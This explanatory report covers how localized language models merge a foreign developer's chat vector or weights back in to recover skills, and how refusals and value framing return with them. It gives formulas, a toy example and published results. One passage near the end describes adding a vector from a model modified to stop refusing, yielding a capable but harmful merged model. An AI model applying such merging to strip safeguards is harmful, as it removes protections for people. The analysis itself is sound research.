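# Chat vectors and model merging in localized language models: recovering lost skills and re-importing the original developer's values

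## How a foreign model is localized, and why its weights are merged back

A localized language model is one that a government, university or company has adapted from an existing model, usually a foreign one, to suit its own language, knowledge and norms. Adapters start from an open-weight model, whose developer lets anyone download the weights, the billions of numbers that determine what the model writes in reply to a given text. Meta's Llama models, from the United States, and Alibaba's Qwen models, from China, are common choices. Adaptation improves the model's use of the local language but often makes it lose some of its earlier skills. Adapters can try to restore those skills with little computation by mixing in part of the foreign developer's own finished chat model, either by adding or averaging weights. The foreign developer trained that chat model to decline certain requests and to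 treat contested subjects in certain ways, and those habits may return along with the skills.

Cost is a major reason institutions adapt existing models rather than build their own. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that training a 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model took about 6.4 million graphics processor (GPU) hours. Singapore's government-funded SEA-LION project adapted a Llama model of that size to Southeast Asian languages in about 76,000 GPU hours. A government that adapts a model keeps the original's general abilities and adds its own knowledge, norms and constraints.

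### From raw text to a local assistant

Developers make a chat model in two stages, starting with pretraining. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. A language model's task is to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining produces a pretrained checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. The pretrained model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, because it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it.

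Post-training turns a base model into an instruct checkpoint, the finished chat model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example requests paired with good answers. Preference training then rewards the kinds of answers people prefer and penalizes the kinds they don't. Someone has to decide which kinds to reward and when the model should decline to answer.

Localization usually repeats the same stages in order, starting from the pretrained checkpoint. In *EstLLM*, a typical recent project, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) took a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion weights and gave it continued pretraining, which is more training on raw text. Their mixture had 35.7 billion tokens (words or fragments of words), of which 8.6 billion were Estonian and the rest English, computer code, mathematics and instruction material. They then did supervised fine-tuning on 766,000 pairs of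 instructions and responses, most of them English. They had no Estonian dataset for the preference stage, so they used an English one.

*Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026), which describes a Slovene model, states that continued pretraining builds up knowledge of the language and culture, and supervised fine-tuning enables the model to express it. An institution that wants different values as well as a different language can write its own example answers and preferences for the later stages. This is national re-alignment. Lu and colleagues warn that alignment often needs purpose-built datasets that take much time and staff to produce. The Estonian team wanted language ability and did not attempt re-alignment, so the judgements that shaped its preference stage came from English data even before any merging.

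### Forgetting

Training on new material changes the same weights that hold the old skills, and if the new material doesn't use a skill, nothing in the training protects it. The resulting loss is called forgetting, or "catastrophic forgetting" in technical papers. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026), on a model adapted to support Welsh, defines it as a model's tendency to lose earlier capabilities after fine-tuning.

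In *Chat Vector*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2's chat model further on Traditional Chinese text, then fine-tuned it on single question-and-answer pairs. In one test conversation, a user told the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt", and it failed to recall it later. The fine-tuning data had contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and the model had lost the ability to retain an earlier instruction.

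The usual defence is replay, which mixes some of the original training data into the new. But developers who release weights often withhold their pretraining data, as *Continually Adding New Languages to Multilingual Language Models* (2025) notes. The Estonian team had to approximate Llama's mixture from Meta's published description. Gentler training is another option, but it can also fail. *Thomson* (2026), a report on adapting large models for sovereign use, tested lower learning rates, shorter schedules and low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of the full set of weights. After post-training, none of the resulting models beat one that had skipped continued pretraining, either in the target domain or in general ability.

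Many national models therefore end up with uneven skills. *Typhoon-S* (Pipatanakul and Taveekitworachai, 2026) describes locally adapted models that do well on Thai school and knowledge exams but lag behind the leading models in following instructions and using software tools. This is partly due to forgetting and partly because a small team cannot match the post-training that a large developer gives its own chat model.

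### Adding and averaging

Merging offers a way to borrow that post-training. It combines the weights of two or more models into one without further training, though the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* (Crisostomi, 2026) also includes methods that use a little optimization. Either way, the appeal is that the foreign developer has already done the training and the merge itself is arithmetic. The models must share an architecture, because the arithmetic pairs their weights position by position. The model that supplies the missing skills is called the donor.

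One form of merging uses a task vector, which is the change in each of a model's weights from before fine-tuning to after. According to *Enhancing Japanese Large Language Models with Reasoning Vectors* (2025), Ilharco and colleagues proposed in 2023 that adding a task vector to a model could improve it at the task without additional training. A chat vector is the task vector for a developer's entire post-training, calculated by subtracting the pretrained checkpoint from the instruct checkpoint. An adapter who adds it to a localized model hopes to apply, in one step, the changes that turned the foreign model into an assistant.

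Weight averaging blends the localized weights directly with those of the model before localization, without a subtraction step. A single number, the merge coefficient, sets the proportion of each. *ORBIT* (2026) credits work from 2022 with the idea of blending a fine-tuned model with its pretrained original to reduce forgetting. In *Thomson*, the model had already been post-trained before localization. Averaging with such a model draws on its developer's choices about refusals and values as well as its general skills.

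The timing of the merge also matters. The Estonian team added Llama's chat vector last, after its own fine-tuning and preference training. An institution that did the same after a national re-alignment would be adding the foreign developer's post-training on top of its own. In *Thomson* the merge comes earlier, and the localizing team's own post-training follows it, which at least gives the team a chance to overwrite what it does not want.

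### A method from Taiwan

Huang and seven colleagues at Taiwan's National Applied Research Laboratories, National Taiwan University and National Central University introduced the chat vector in October 2023. They wanted to spare teams working in other languages the most difficult stage of localization, preference training, which requires agreed criteria, human judgements in the target language, and enough computing power to run several models at once. Their method reduced localization to continued pretraining followed by adding the chat vector, though they found that supervised fine-tuning before the addition usually helped.

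Huang and colleagues intended their method to transfer values. In their abstract, they promise "instruction following and human value alignment", and they list the ability to decline inappropriate requests among the method's benefits. The values were those Meta had trained into Llama 2's chat model. Huang and colleagues could not obtain the data Meta had used for that training, so they could not look up which preferences their vector contained.

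The same laboratories hosted much of TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine, a programme that Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council started in 2023 to produce a Traditional Chinese model. According to NCHC's *TAIDE has achieved success in one year* (2024), one of the laboratories' centres set up the computing and another collected and screened the training text. Yang's *NSTC releases new AI language model* reported that the council wanted to tackle the information bias often present in international models and to take Taiwanese culture and values into account.

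TAIDE had little hardware. Lee Yuh-jye, a convener of the project, compared its 72 GPUs with the 24,000 behind Llama 3 and said that the team had to "play smart", according to AI Taiwan's *Applications of Taiwan's new AI dialogue engine highlighted*. TAIDE's developers therefore built on Llama. A shared host does not show that they put a chat vector into the models they released, but it does show that the effort to build a model with Taiwanese values was close to work on a shortcut that imports an American company's idea of a good answer.

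### What may come back

Four different things could return with a merge, and a test for one of them says little about the others.

Developers who localize a model merge weights back in to recover lost skills, such as following instructions. Given the request "Summarize this pension notice in three sentences and put the deadline first," a model that has lost this skill may write a page and mention the deadline only near the end. If the merge works, the model writes three sentences and starts with the deadline.

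A harm refusal is a refusal to help someone do damage. Most chat models should refuse to answer "How do I get into my neighbour's bank account?", but a localized model that has lost this behaviour may explain how to do it.

Topic refusals look similar but are caused by the political sensitivity of the subject. For example, answering "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" endangers nobody, but he was a Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom the Chinese government imprisoned. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu asked models from China and elsewhere 145 questions about Chinese politics. The refusals included an apology from ChatGLM, a Chinese model, that as an AI assistant it could provide only objective information. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI to uphold "core socialist values", but Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove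 that regulation caused the refusals.

The fourth kind is harder to spot because the model does answer. Asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model left out the Great Firewall, the country's system for blocking foreign sites, and wrote that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law. This is political framing, the choice of facts and terms that favour one side. A value default is similarly hard to spot, but it affects questions that need not be political. "Should I turn down a job abroad to look after my parents?" has no neutral answer, and a model that regularly counsels independence, or regularly counsels duty, gives a position the user didn't ask for.

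Harm refusals and topic refusals can be hard to separate. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses political persuasion as its test case. A developer may want a model to refuse requests for propaganda or targeted manipulation but still answer factual questions about civics. Safety training can overshoot and make the model refuse harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. An adapter who brings back a foreign model's harm refusals could therefore also bring back some accidental topic refusals.

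Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have kept certain subjects largely out of the Chinese-language text on which models train. Such gaps are already present in the pretrained checkpoint, so a localized model can inherit them even without merging. A chat vector can add only the changes made later, in post-training.

### Whether their return is a loss

Hardly anyone objects to recovering skills. Over the rest, people disagree, partly because they want different things from a national model.

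The case for keeping foreign values out is about who sets the terms of public discussion. Lu and colleagues argue that a language model influences how issues are framed for citizens and which conclusions seem reasonable to them, and that a government relying on someone else's model may give up control over subjects such as history and national identity. A 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times warned more urgently that if Taiwanese people widely adopted Chinese models, China could shape their thinking, culture and values. On this view, a merge that brings back foreign framing defeats the purpose of localization, no matter how much it improves the model's summaries.

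Users may see it differently, and they can choose another model. Lu and colleagues tell governments to ask whether people will use the national model at all, citing an estimate that three American companies hold 88 percent of the market for business access to language models. That figure reflects quality and convenience at least as much as values, so it is weak evidence about whose norms people prefer. Still, a parent may well want a model that a child uses to refuse harmful requests as the foreign developer's model does. And where a state trains its model to avoid a subject, citizens who want to read about that subject benefit if merging restores the foreign model's willingness to answer, though the ministry that commissioned the model would consider this a defect.

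The original developer's country also matters. If a government outside China adapts a Chinese model and a merge restores refusals about Chinese politics, the government and its citizens are probably both worse off. Refusals meant to prevent harm raise a smaller version of the problem, since laws differ between countries. Lu and colleagues observe that general-purpose models can fall back on the legal assumptions of dominant foreign jurisdictions. A refusal that fits American law may block a request that is legal elsewhere.

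An institution is better off choosing a foreign model whose training it can inspect. The Jupiter-N team picked its starting model partly because the developer had disclosed all of the pretraining and post-training data, so adapters can look up what the model learned to refuse. Most developers of open-weight models do not disclose all of this data, so an adapter who adds back their post-training has to test the merged model to find out what that post-training taught the model.

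## What adding or averaging weights carries over in theory

A merge is arithmetic, so a localizing team can work out on paper how much of the foreign developer's post-training ends up in the merged weights. P is the pretrained checkpoint and C is the chat vector, so the foreign instruct checkpoint is P + C. D is the change from localization, or the localized model minus the checkpoint the team started from. D includes everything the team trained in, from grammar and local history to any national re-alignment, as well as any damage the training did to older skills.

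### Three recipes

In the addition recipe, the team localizes the pretrained checkpoint, which gives P + D. It then adds the chat vector, multiplied by a merge coefficient k:

merged model = P + D + kC

Huang and colleagues wrote their basic formula without a coefficient, which amounts to k = 1, though they also tried k = 0.5.

In the averaging recipe, the team localizes the instruct checkpoint instead. The starting point is P + C and the localized model is P + C + D. The team then blends a share m of the localized model with a share 1 − m of the instruct checkpoint:

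merged model = m(P + C + D) + (1 − m)(P + C) = P + C + mD

P and C appear in both models, so they come through the blend whole. Only D shrinks.

The third recipe gives each change its own coefficient:

merged model = P + aC + bD

Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues at Microsoft used this form in *BYOL* (2026) to adapt Google's Gemma 3 models to Chichewa, a language of Malawi, and to Māori. They localized the pretrained checkpoint, as in the addition recipe. They searched only coefficient pairs with a + b = 1, and for Chichewa they chose b = 0.6, which gave the best average of Chichewa and English test scores. With a + b = 1, the formula is a weighted average of the instruct checkpoint and the localized model, so both changes shrink. The Chichewa model gets 40 percent of the foreign post-training and 60 percent of the localization.

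| Recipe | Foreign post-training | Localization | With the coefficient at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, P + D + kC | strength k | whole | the localized model, unmerged |
| Averaging, P + C + mD | whole | strength m | the foreign instruct checkpoint |
| Two coefficients with a + b = 1 | strength 1 − b | strength b | the foreign instruct checkpoint (b = 0) |

If a government has trained its own values into the model, addition leaves that re-alignment at full strength but adds the foreign developer's post-training. Averaging weakens the re-alignment, because the national values are part of D and shrink with the rest of it. "We averaged our model with the original" can describe either the second or the third recipe, so an outsider needs to know which checkpoint the team started from to tell them apart. If a team added a chat vector to a model localized from the instruct checkpoint, it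 would get P + (1 + k)C + D, which contains the foreign post-training at more than its original strength.

Two localized models can have the same formula for their weights and still behave differently. Huang and colleagues localized Llama 2 for Traditional Chinese in two ways, both using continued pretraining and fine-tuning. The first version started from Meta's chat model, while the second started from the pretrained checkpoint and had the chat vector added at the end. Both can be written as P + C + D, the pretrained weights plus the chat vector plus the change from localization training. When GPT-4 graded their answers to 80 questions out of ten, the first scored 6.46 and the second 7.37. The two D's differ because training that starts from a chat model can overwrite parts of C, in which case D includes a partial reversal of C. This reversal is how forgetting appears in the weights. Averaging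 restores skills because it shrinks D and so undoes some of the reversal. But a national re-alignment that teaches a chat model to answer questions it used to refuse is also a partial reversal of C, so averaging undoes some of it as well.

### A toy example

Suppose a model refuses to answer "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" when a single number, its refusal score, is above zero, and answers when the score is below zero. Suppose also that P contributes nothing to the score, and that C and D contribute in proportion to their coefficients. All the numbers here are invented.

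In the addition case, the foreign developer's post-training contributes +2.0 to the refusal score and the national re-alignment contributes −1.5. Before the merge, the localized model has only the −1.5, so it answers. Adding the whole chat vector raises the score to +0.5, and the model refuses. Adding half of it gives 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the model still answers. The behaviour flips when k, the fraction of the chat vector added, passes 0.75.

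In the averaging case, C again contributes +2.0, but D contributes −3.0 because the re-alignment started from a model that already refused and so required a larger change. The localized model has a score of −1.0 and answers. Blending it with the foreign original at m = 0.6 gives 2.0 − 1.8 = +0.2, so the blend refuses again, although 60 percent of it comes from the localized model. The switch between refusing and answering occurs at m = 0.67.

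We can also assume a skill score out of 100 for following instructions. It is 40 + 30k for addition, because the chat vector supplies the skill, and 80 − 25m for averaging, because localization damaged the skill.

| Recipe | Coefficient | Refusal score | Behaviour | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | k = 0 (no merge) | −1.5 | answers | 40 |
| Addition | k = 0.5 | −0.5 | answers | 55 |
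| Addition | k = 1 | +0.5 | refuses | 70 |
| Averaging | m = 1 (no merge) | −1.0 | answers | 55 |
| Averaging | m = 0.6 | +0.2 | refuses | 65 |
| Averaging | m = 0 | +2.0 | refuses | 80 |

A ministry that requires a skill score of at least 60 can still have a model that answers the question if it sets k between 0.67 and 0.75, or m between 0.67 and 0.80. If it requires at least 65, no setting of either recipe meets both requirements. With either recipe, a team that picks its coefficient by skill tests alone will move towards settings at which the model refuses, without noticing.

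Each question has its own flip point. If the re-alignment data barely covered another subject, D might contribute only −0.5 there, and the model would refuse a question about it even at k = 0.5. If the data covered a subject heavily and D contributes −2.5, the model answers at k = 1. A merge can therefore bring back only some refusals, and a handful of test questions can easily miss them.

### When the sums hold

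The recipes assume that the models' weights can be meaningfully combined, which a shared architecture does not guarantee. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) combined only models that started from the same pretrained weights.

The shared starting checkpoint matters because the position of a unit inside a network is arbitrary. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that reordering a layer's hidden units along with their connections does not change the network's output. Two networks trained separately may therefore store the same feature in different places, and averaging them position by position mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning from a common checkpoint keeps the units in place. A chat vector from Qwen therefore cannot repair a model localized from Llama, even if the two models have the same shape.

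The distance between the models also matters. Song and Zheng give a standard bound for the midpoint between two models with a common starting point. The midpoint's loss (its prediction error) exceeds the average loss of the two models by at most a constant times the squared distance between them. Localization can make that distance large. *Language Models are Super Mario* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) reports that supervised fine-tuning usually changes each weight by no more than about 0.002, whereas continued pretraining can quickly produce changes of around 0.03. If the total distance also grew fifteenfold, the maximum excess loss allowed by the bound would be 225 times larger. The actual excess may be smaller, and the bound assumes that both models are near a low point of the same loss, which is at best roughly true of a Thai-language model and an English chat model. The bound also covers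 only average prediction error, so a merged model could fall well within it and still comply with a request that the chat model would refuse.

Ilharco and colleagues found that higher learning rates, which make bigger changes at each training step, harmed merged models more than they harmed the separate models that went into them. Someone adapting a model can choose the learning rate used to produce D, but not the one used to produce C.

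The vocabularies have to match, because a language model's first and last layers have one row of weights for each token. Localizing teams often add tokens for their own language, so these layers no longer match in size. Huang and colleagues had this problem with Breeze, a Traditional Chinese model built on Mistral 7B. They left out the first and last layers and added the chat vector to the rest at half strength. The merged model scored 7.77 on their conversation test, against 7.34 for Breeze's own instruction-tuned version, so the method can work without those two layers.

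The last condition is that the effects of C and D add up roughly as the weights do. This is not guaranteed, because a neural network is not a linear function of its weights, but it often holds in practice. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on eight tasks, such as reading digits and recognizing traffic signs, and added the resulting task vectors. Models built from pairs of vectors kept an average of 98.9 percent of the specialized models' accuracy, and the best model built from all eight kept 91.2 percent. The vectors were close to orthogonal (at right angles), except where tasks resembled each other. Ilharco and colleagues suspect that this near-orthogonality keeps the vectors from interfering with one another.

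Crisostomi offers one reason why adding weights works. Under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the weights to reduce the error on some data. Adding C to a localized model would then resemble training that model on the foreign developer's post-training data, including any data that shaped refusals. The approximation is closest for a single pass over the data, so it can only be loose for a commercial chat model that went through several stages of post-training.

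### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023) defined this condition precisely in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* and called it weight disentanglement. Each task has its own set of inputs, and the sets do not overlap. A model is disentangled if its output is a sum of parts, one for each task vector, where each part depends on no other task vector and is zero for inputs outside its task. Adding a traffic-sign vector then changes only how the model handles traffic signs.

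They first ruled out the simpler explanation that fine-tuning moves the weights so little that the network behaves as if it were linear. They replaced their smallest image model with its linear approximation and added the same eight task vectors. Average accuracy was 57.1 percent, compared with 71.4 percent when the vectors were added to the real model, so merging also depends on the network's nonlinear behavior. The ablations in *Distilling Linearized Behavior into Non-Linear Fine-Tuning for Effective Task Arithmetic* (2026) support this, indicating that confining each vector's effect to its own inputs matters most.

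Disentanglement also has a limited range. In the image model, it was strong near the pretrained weights and weakened once the coefficients rose above 1. Plain addition, which gives both C and D coefficients of 1, is at the edge of that range. Disentanglement seems to come from pretraining. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues fine-tuned the same architecture from random weights, the separate models reached an average accuracy of 48.5 percent, but adding their task vectors gave 5.5 percent, about the same as guessing.

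Localization doesn't fit the definition well, because C and D affect some of the same inputs. If the chat vector affected only English prompts and localization affected only Chinese ones, the two would never interfere, but the chat vector would also do nothing for a Chinese-speaking user. Huang and colleagues' method works because C also affects the model's behavior in the new language. Both the foreign post-training and the re-alignment may have changed how the model answers a question about national history in the national language, and the theory doesn't guarantee what the result will be. Additive effects are therefore better supported for skills that only one side taught than for values on which the two sides disagree.

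Someone adapting a model can at least measure the angle between C and D before merging. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) proves that a certain property of a model is sufficient for disentanglement and also produces orthogonal weight vectors. It doesn't prove that orthogonal vectors imply disentanglement, so orthogonality is only an encouraging sign. Two vectors can be orthogonal overall and still have opposite effects on a particular refusal, as C and D do in the toy example.

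### What SLERP, TIES and DARE change

Merging software offers several refinements of these sums. *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing* (2025) describes three common ones, SLERP, TIES and DARE.

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, replaces the straight line between two models with an arc. The midpoint of the straight line between two equally long vectors at right angles is 29 percent shorter than either vector, and the arc avoids this shrinkage. But a localized model and its foreign original both consist mostly of P, so the angle between them is usually small and the arc runs very close to the line. SLERP therefore gives roughly P + C + mD again for the second recipe.

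TIES deals with clashes between task vectors, weight by weight. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, describe three steps:

1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes, for example the top 20 percent, and setting the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, add up the remaining changes and keep the sign of the total, so that the direction with more movement wins.
3. Average the changes that have the winning sign and ignore the others.

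Suppose that C raises a certain weight by 0.003 and D lowers it by 0.001. Plain addition gives +0.002. If both changes survive the trimming, TIES keeps the +0.003 and discards the localizing team's change, though it would discard the foreign developer's change if the sizes were reversed. Continued pretraining makes much larger changes than fine-tuning, so after a lot of it, TIES should usually keep D's change when the two conflict. That favours localization, though not necessarily the national values. If the re-alignment was a light fine-tune that touched weights the language training had left alone, its changes are among the smallest in D, and the trimming removes them first. Yadav and colleagues found that keeping the top 20 percent of changes did not hurt average performance on eleven tasks, but that kind of score could stay the same even if the re-alignment were lost.

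DARE stands for "drop and rescale". It sets a randomly chosen share p of the changes in a task vector to zero and divides the rest by 1 − p. If p is 0.9, one change in ten survives, at ten times its size. Yu and colleagues show that this keeps the expected output of a single linear layer the same, because each change survives with probability 1 − p and is scaled up by 1/(1 − p). They could remove 90 percent of the fine-tuning changes, and sometimes 99 percent, with little loss, although *From Task-Specific Models to Unified Systems* (2025) reports that performance degrades significantly at rates as high as 99 percent. After continued pretraining, the changes were too large for DARE to work, so an adapter could apply it to C but probably not to D.

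Dropping nine tenths of a chat vector probably doesn't remove most of the foreign values, because the cancellation between dropping and rescaling applies equally to every effect of the vector. In the toy example, C's expected contribution to the refusal score is +2.0 both before and after DARE.

### Can one coefficient separate skills from values?

The usual formulas for TIES and DARE also end by multiplying by a single coefficient. *AP-BMM* (2025) writes both as the base model plus α times the sum of the edited task vectors. This suggests a general reason not to expect a merge to bring back the skills alone. If the chat vector C is split into a part S that carries skills and a part V that carries refusals and values, then kC = kS + kV. Any k scales both parts equally, so anyone who wants 80 percent of the skills has to take 80 percent of the values. The same applies to averaging, where scaling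 D by m shrinks the damage to old skills and the national values together.

This is correct for weights, but behaviour doesn't have to change in proportion. Huang and colleagues added a chat vector to Chinese-LLaMA, a model that other developers had already localized. With the full vector, the model often replied in English. In the version that had been through continued pretraining and fine-tuning, only 48.1 percent of replies to a set of safety prompts were in Chinese. Halving the vector's coefficient raised this to 100 percent. The conversation score stayed level, at 7.89 against 7.86, and unsafe replies to prompts involving insults stayed rare, at 1.5 percent against 2.0. The smaller coefficient removed the English replies but kept the conversational skill because the skill needed less of the vector.

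Halving the coefficient also stopped the English replies in the version without fine-tuning, but the conversation score fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe replies to the insult prompts rose from 2.5 percent to 47.5 percent. Skill and refusals fell together, consistent with the argument. The fine-tuned model probably needed less of the vector because it already had conversational skill of its own. Some range of coefficients may therefore provide enough skill without carrying over the original developer's values, as in the toy example at a required skill score of 60, but developers adapting a model can find it only by testing both skills and values at several coefficients.

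The argument is much weaker if the developer adapting the model can set more than one coefficient. In principle, a and b can be set separately, and raising b above 1 would strengthen the national re-alignment while keeping all of C. In the toy example for addition, a = 1 and b = 1.5 give a refusal score of 2.0 − 2.25 = −0.25, so the model answers even with the chat vector at full strength. But b = 1.5 scales D beyond the range in which Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that effects add up reliably. Fixing a + b = 1 again leaves the developer only one coefficient to set.

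Another option is to split C itself. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives each layer of the network its own weight. The method compares a specialized model's changes with the chat vector layer by layer and turns down the layers where the two look alike, on the assumption that those layers mainly carry instruction following. Merging three task vectors into a Gemma 2 model this way gave a score of 84.3 percent on school mathematics problems, compared with 82.4 percent for plain addition. The method separates instruction following from skills such as mathematics. Using it to separate instruction following from values would require measurements showing that values sit in different layers.

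Weight changes can also be split by training stage. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the changes from supervised fine-tuning and from reinforcement learning (training by reward) are nearly orthogonal, and it transfers the reinforcement learning changes as a separate skill vector. Anyone adapting a foreign chat model could do the same only if the original developer had published the checkpoint between the two stages. Even then, refusals may come from both stages.

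A behaviour can also have its own vector. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8 to 0.8 percent with little loss of fluency, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. Chen and colleagues instead added a vector taken from a Gemma model that someone had modified to stop refusing. Combining this vector with a mathematics vector by plain addition produced a model that GPT-4 rated 3.7 out of 5 for harmfulness and that still solved 82 percent of the mathematics problems. These are the clearest cases against the one-coefficient argument, because the behaviour changed a lot while the skill remained. Both depend on having a model that differs from its parent mainly in the behaviour being changed. Such models are easy to download for harm refusals,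 but somebody would probably have to train one for the political framing of one country's history.

The simplest way around this problem is to change the donor. Any chat model built on the same pretrained checkpoint can supply a C. Huang and colleagues got similar conversation scores using Meta's chat model (7.03) and two chat models that other groups had built on Llama 2, which were Tulu 2 (6.85) and Xwin (7.28). They did not compare what the three donors refuse. Someone adapting a model could make that comparison and pick the donor whose refusals are closest to what the country wants, and then one coefficient might be enough.

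### Values already in the pretrained weights

P has a coefficient of 1 in all three recipes, so at any setting of k, m, a or b, the merged model contains whatever the foreign model learned from raw text. Only further training, which here means D, can counteract that learning.

Testing a localized model both with and without the merge shows how much of a score the merge added and how much came from P and the localization itself. Suppose a score for slanted framing works like the refusal score, with P contributing +0.8, D −0.5 and C +0.2. After addition at k = 1 the total is +0.5, and an auditor who tested only the merged model might blame the chat vector. Without the merge the total would have been +0.3, so most of the slant was already there.

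## Experiments on recovered skills

Comparing a localized model with the foreign instruct checkpoint shows which skills localization damaged, and comparing it with the merged model shows how much of the damage the merge repaired. Few experiments report results for all three models on the same test. The choice of test matters too, because a model can pass multiple-choice exams in a language and still fail to follow an instruction to answer in three sentences.

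### The first chat vector

Huang and colleagues used Llama 2, now several generations old. They continued pretraining its 13-billion-weight version on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese from news, Wikipedia, government reports, academic abstracts and similar sources. For fine-tuning, they used about 80,000 prompts and responses that GPT-4 had generated, plus some translation and summarization data. They then asked four models the 80 conversation questions, with and without a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). GPT-4 graded the answers, with its own answers counting as a perfect ten.

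| Model | Score | Score with a system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained checkpoint, continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 5.50 |
| Pretrained checkpoint, continued pretraining, chat vector | 7.03 | 6.04 |
| Pretrained checkpoint, continued pretraining, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.37 | 7.06 |
| Chat model, continued pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.46 | 5.89 |

Adding the chat vector made a model that had not been trained on any Chinese instructions outperform one fine-tuned on 80,000 of them. GPT-4 wrote the fine-tuning examples and graded the answers, which, if anything, should have favoured the fine-tuned model.

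The vector helped less where the fine-tuning was already good. The fine-tuned version of Chinese-LLaMA, another team's model, gained 0.28 points from the vector (7.58 to 7.86), while Huang and colleagues' own fine-tuned model gained 1.24. In Korean, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model scored 4.15, and a Korean model with the chat vector instead of fine-tuning scored 6.08. Huang and colleagues used no human graders, so the smaller differences may not matter much to a reader of Chinese or Korean.

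They also tested whether the vector preserved English, using 7-billion-weight models that they trained later on different data. Meta's chat model scored 7.91 on the English questions. After continued pretraining and Chinese fine-tuning, the score was 1.64. With continued pretraining and the chat vector, it was 7.04. That model also did slightly better in Chinese (6.58 against 6.33).

The model that scored 7.04 had skipped the Chinese fine-tuning, and Huang and colleagues did not report an English score for a model that was fine-tuned and then given the vector. The comparison therefore shows that the vector is a safer way to add chat skills than fine-tuning on Chinese alone, but not that it can restore English once fine-tuning has removed it.

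The evidence on retained knowledge is weaker still. It comes from TMMLU+, a set of Traditional Chinese exam questions in 66 subjects. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. The model scored 25.9 percent after continued pretraining, 27.3 percent with fine-tuning added and 26.9 percent with the vector added instead. Huang and colleagues conclude that the vector left knowledge largely intact, but the model knew almost none of the answers before the vector was added, so the test could hardly have detected a loss.

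### Drift into English

The full vector caused Chinese-LLaMA to give some replies in English, most often in the version without fine-tuning. In that version, only 65 percent of the answers to the conversation questions and 20.9 percent of the answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese.

Halving the vector raised these figures to 100 and 99.9 percent, at the cost in conversational skill that only the fine-tuned version avoided.

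The drift makes some of the scores hard to interpret. With the full vector, this version averaged a respectable 7.07, although about a third of its answers were not in Chinese. A user who reads only Chinese would have graded those answers differently.

Some models drifted less. Huang and colleagues' own Traditional Chinese model replied to the safety prompts in Chinese 62.6 percent of the time with the full vector, and always did if they fine-tuned it first. The Korean model answered all the conversation questions in Korean. But fine-tuning did not fix the drift in Chinese-LLaMA, so anyone adapting a model has to measure how often it replies in the target language.

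Newer models can have similar trouble. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained three instruct checkpoints on 5.1 billion words of German medical text, then used SLERP to merge each trained model with its starting checkpoint. They used GPT-4.1 to check 216 answers from each model to medical questions in German for faults. It flagged mixed languages in 12 answers from the original Mistral 7B model and 207 from the merged one. The Qwen2.5 model of about the same size showed no such increase. Doll and colleagues did not count faults in the trained models before merging, so the mixing may have come from the medical training and remained after the merge.

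### Choosing a blend for Chichewa and Māori

Zamir and colleagues had far less text than the Taiwanese team. Their training mixtures had about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. Each mixture was one third real text in the language, one third English educational text machine-translated into it, and one third English. A large language model had first rewritten all of this text for clarity. After continued pretraining and fine-tuning, they merged the resulting model with Google's instruct checkpoint.

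The merged four-billion-weight model averaged 50.9 on a set of Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 for Google's instruct model of the same size and 49.9 for one nearly seven times larger. The Māori results were similar, at 48.4 compared with 37.0 and 45.5. Zamir and colleagues also had GPT-5 compare answers to 1,000 reading questions. GPT-5 chose the merged 12-billion-weight Chichewa model over Google's 27-billion-weight model in 66.5 percent of cases, and rated the merged model about equal to GPT-4o.

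These gains come mostly from the language training. The merge was meant to preserve the model's other abilities. Before merging, the Chichewa model's scores on a multilingual knowledge test had fallen in many other languages. Merging restored nearly all of them to the level of Google's instruct model while keeping the improvement in Chichewa.

To choose the blend, Zamir and colleagues varied the localized model's share from 0 to 1:

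- The Chichewa score rose from 36.9 at a share of 0 to a peak of 51.7 at 0.7.
- The English score peaked at 66.4 with a share of 0.3 and then declined gradually.
- The average of the two languages peaked at 58.1 with the share of 0.6 that they adopted.

Adding some of Google's post-training to the Chichewa specialist improved its Chichewa scores, and adding some of the Chichewa training to Google's model improved its English scores.

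The curve is also fairly flat near its top. Moving from 0.6 to 0.7 raises the Chichewa score by less than a point, and the English score declines slowly. A team that wanted less of the foreign developer's post-training could take 30 percent of it instead of 40 with little effect on these scores. Zamir and colleagues had no reason to look for that setting, since they wanted to keep Google's safety behaviour.

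Most of the Chichewa tests are multiple-choice questions or translations, and the researchers machine-translated ten of the benchmarks. The scores show that the merged model understands Chichewa much better than Google's model does, but they show less about whether it can carry out a detailed request in the language.

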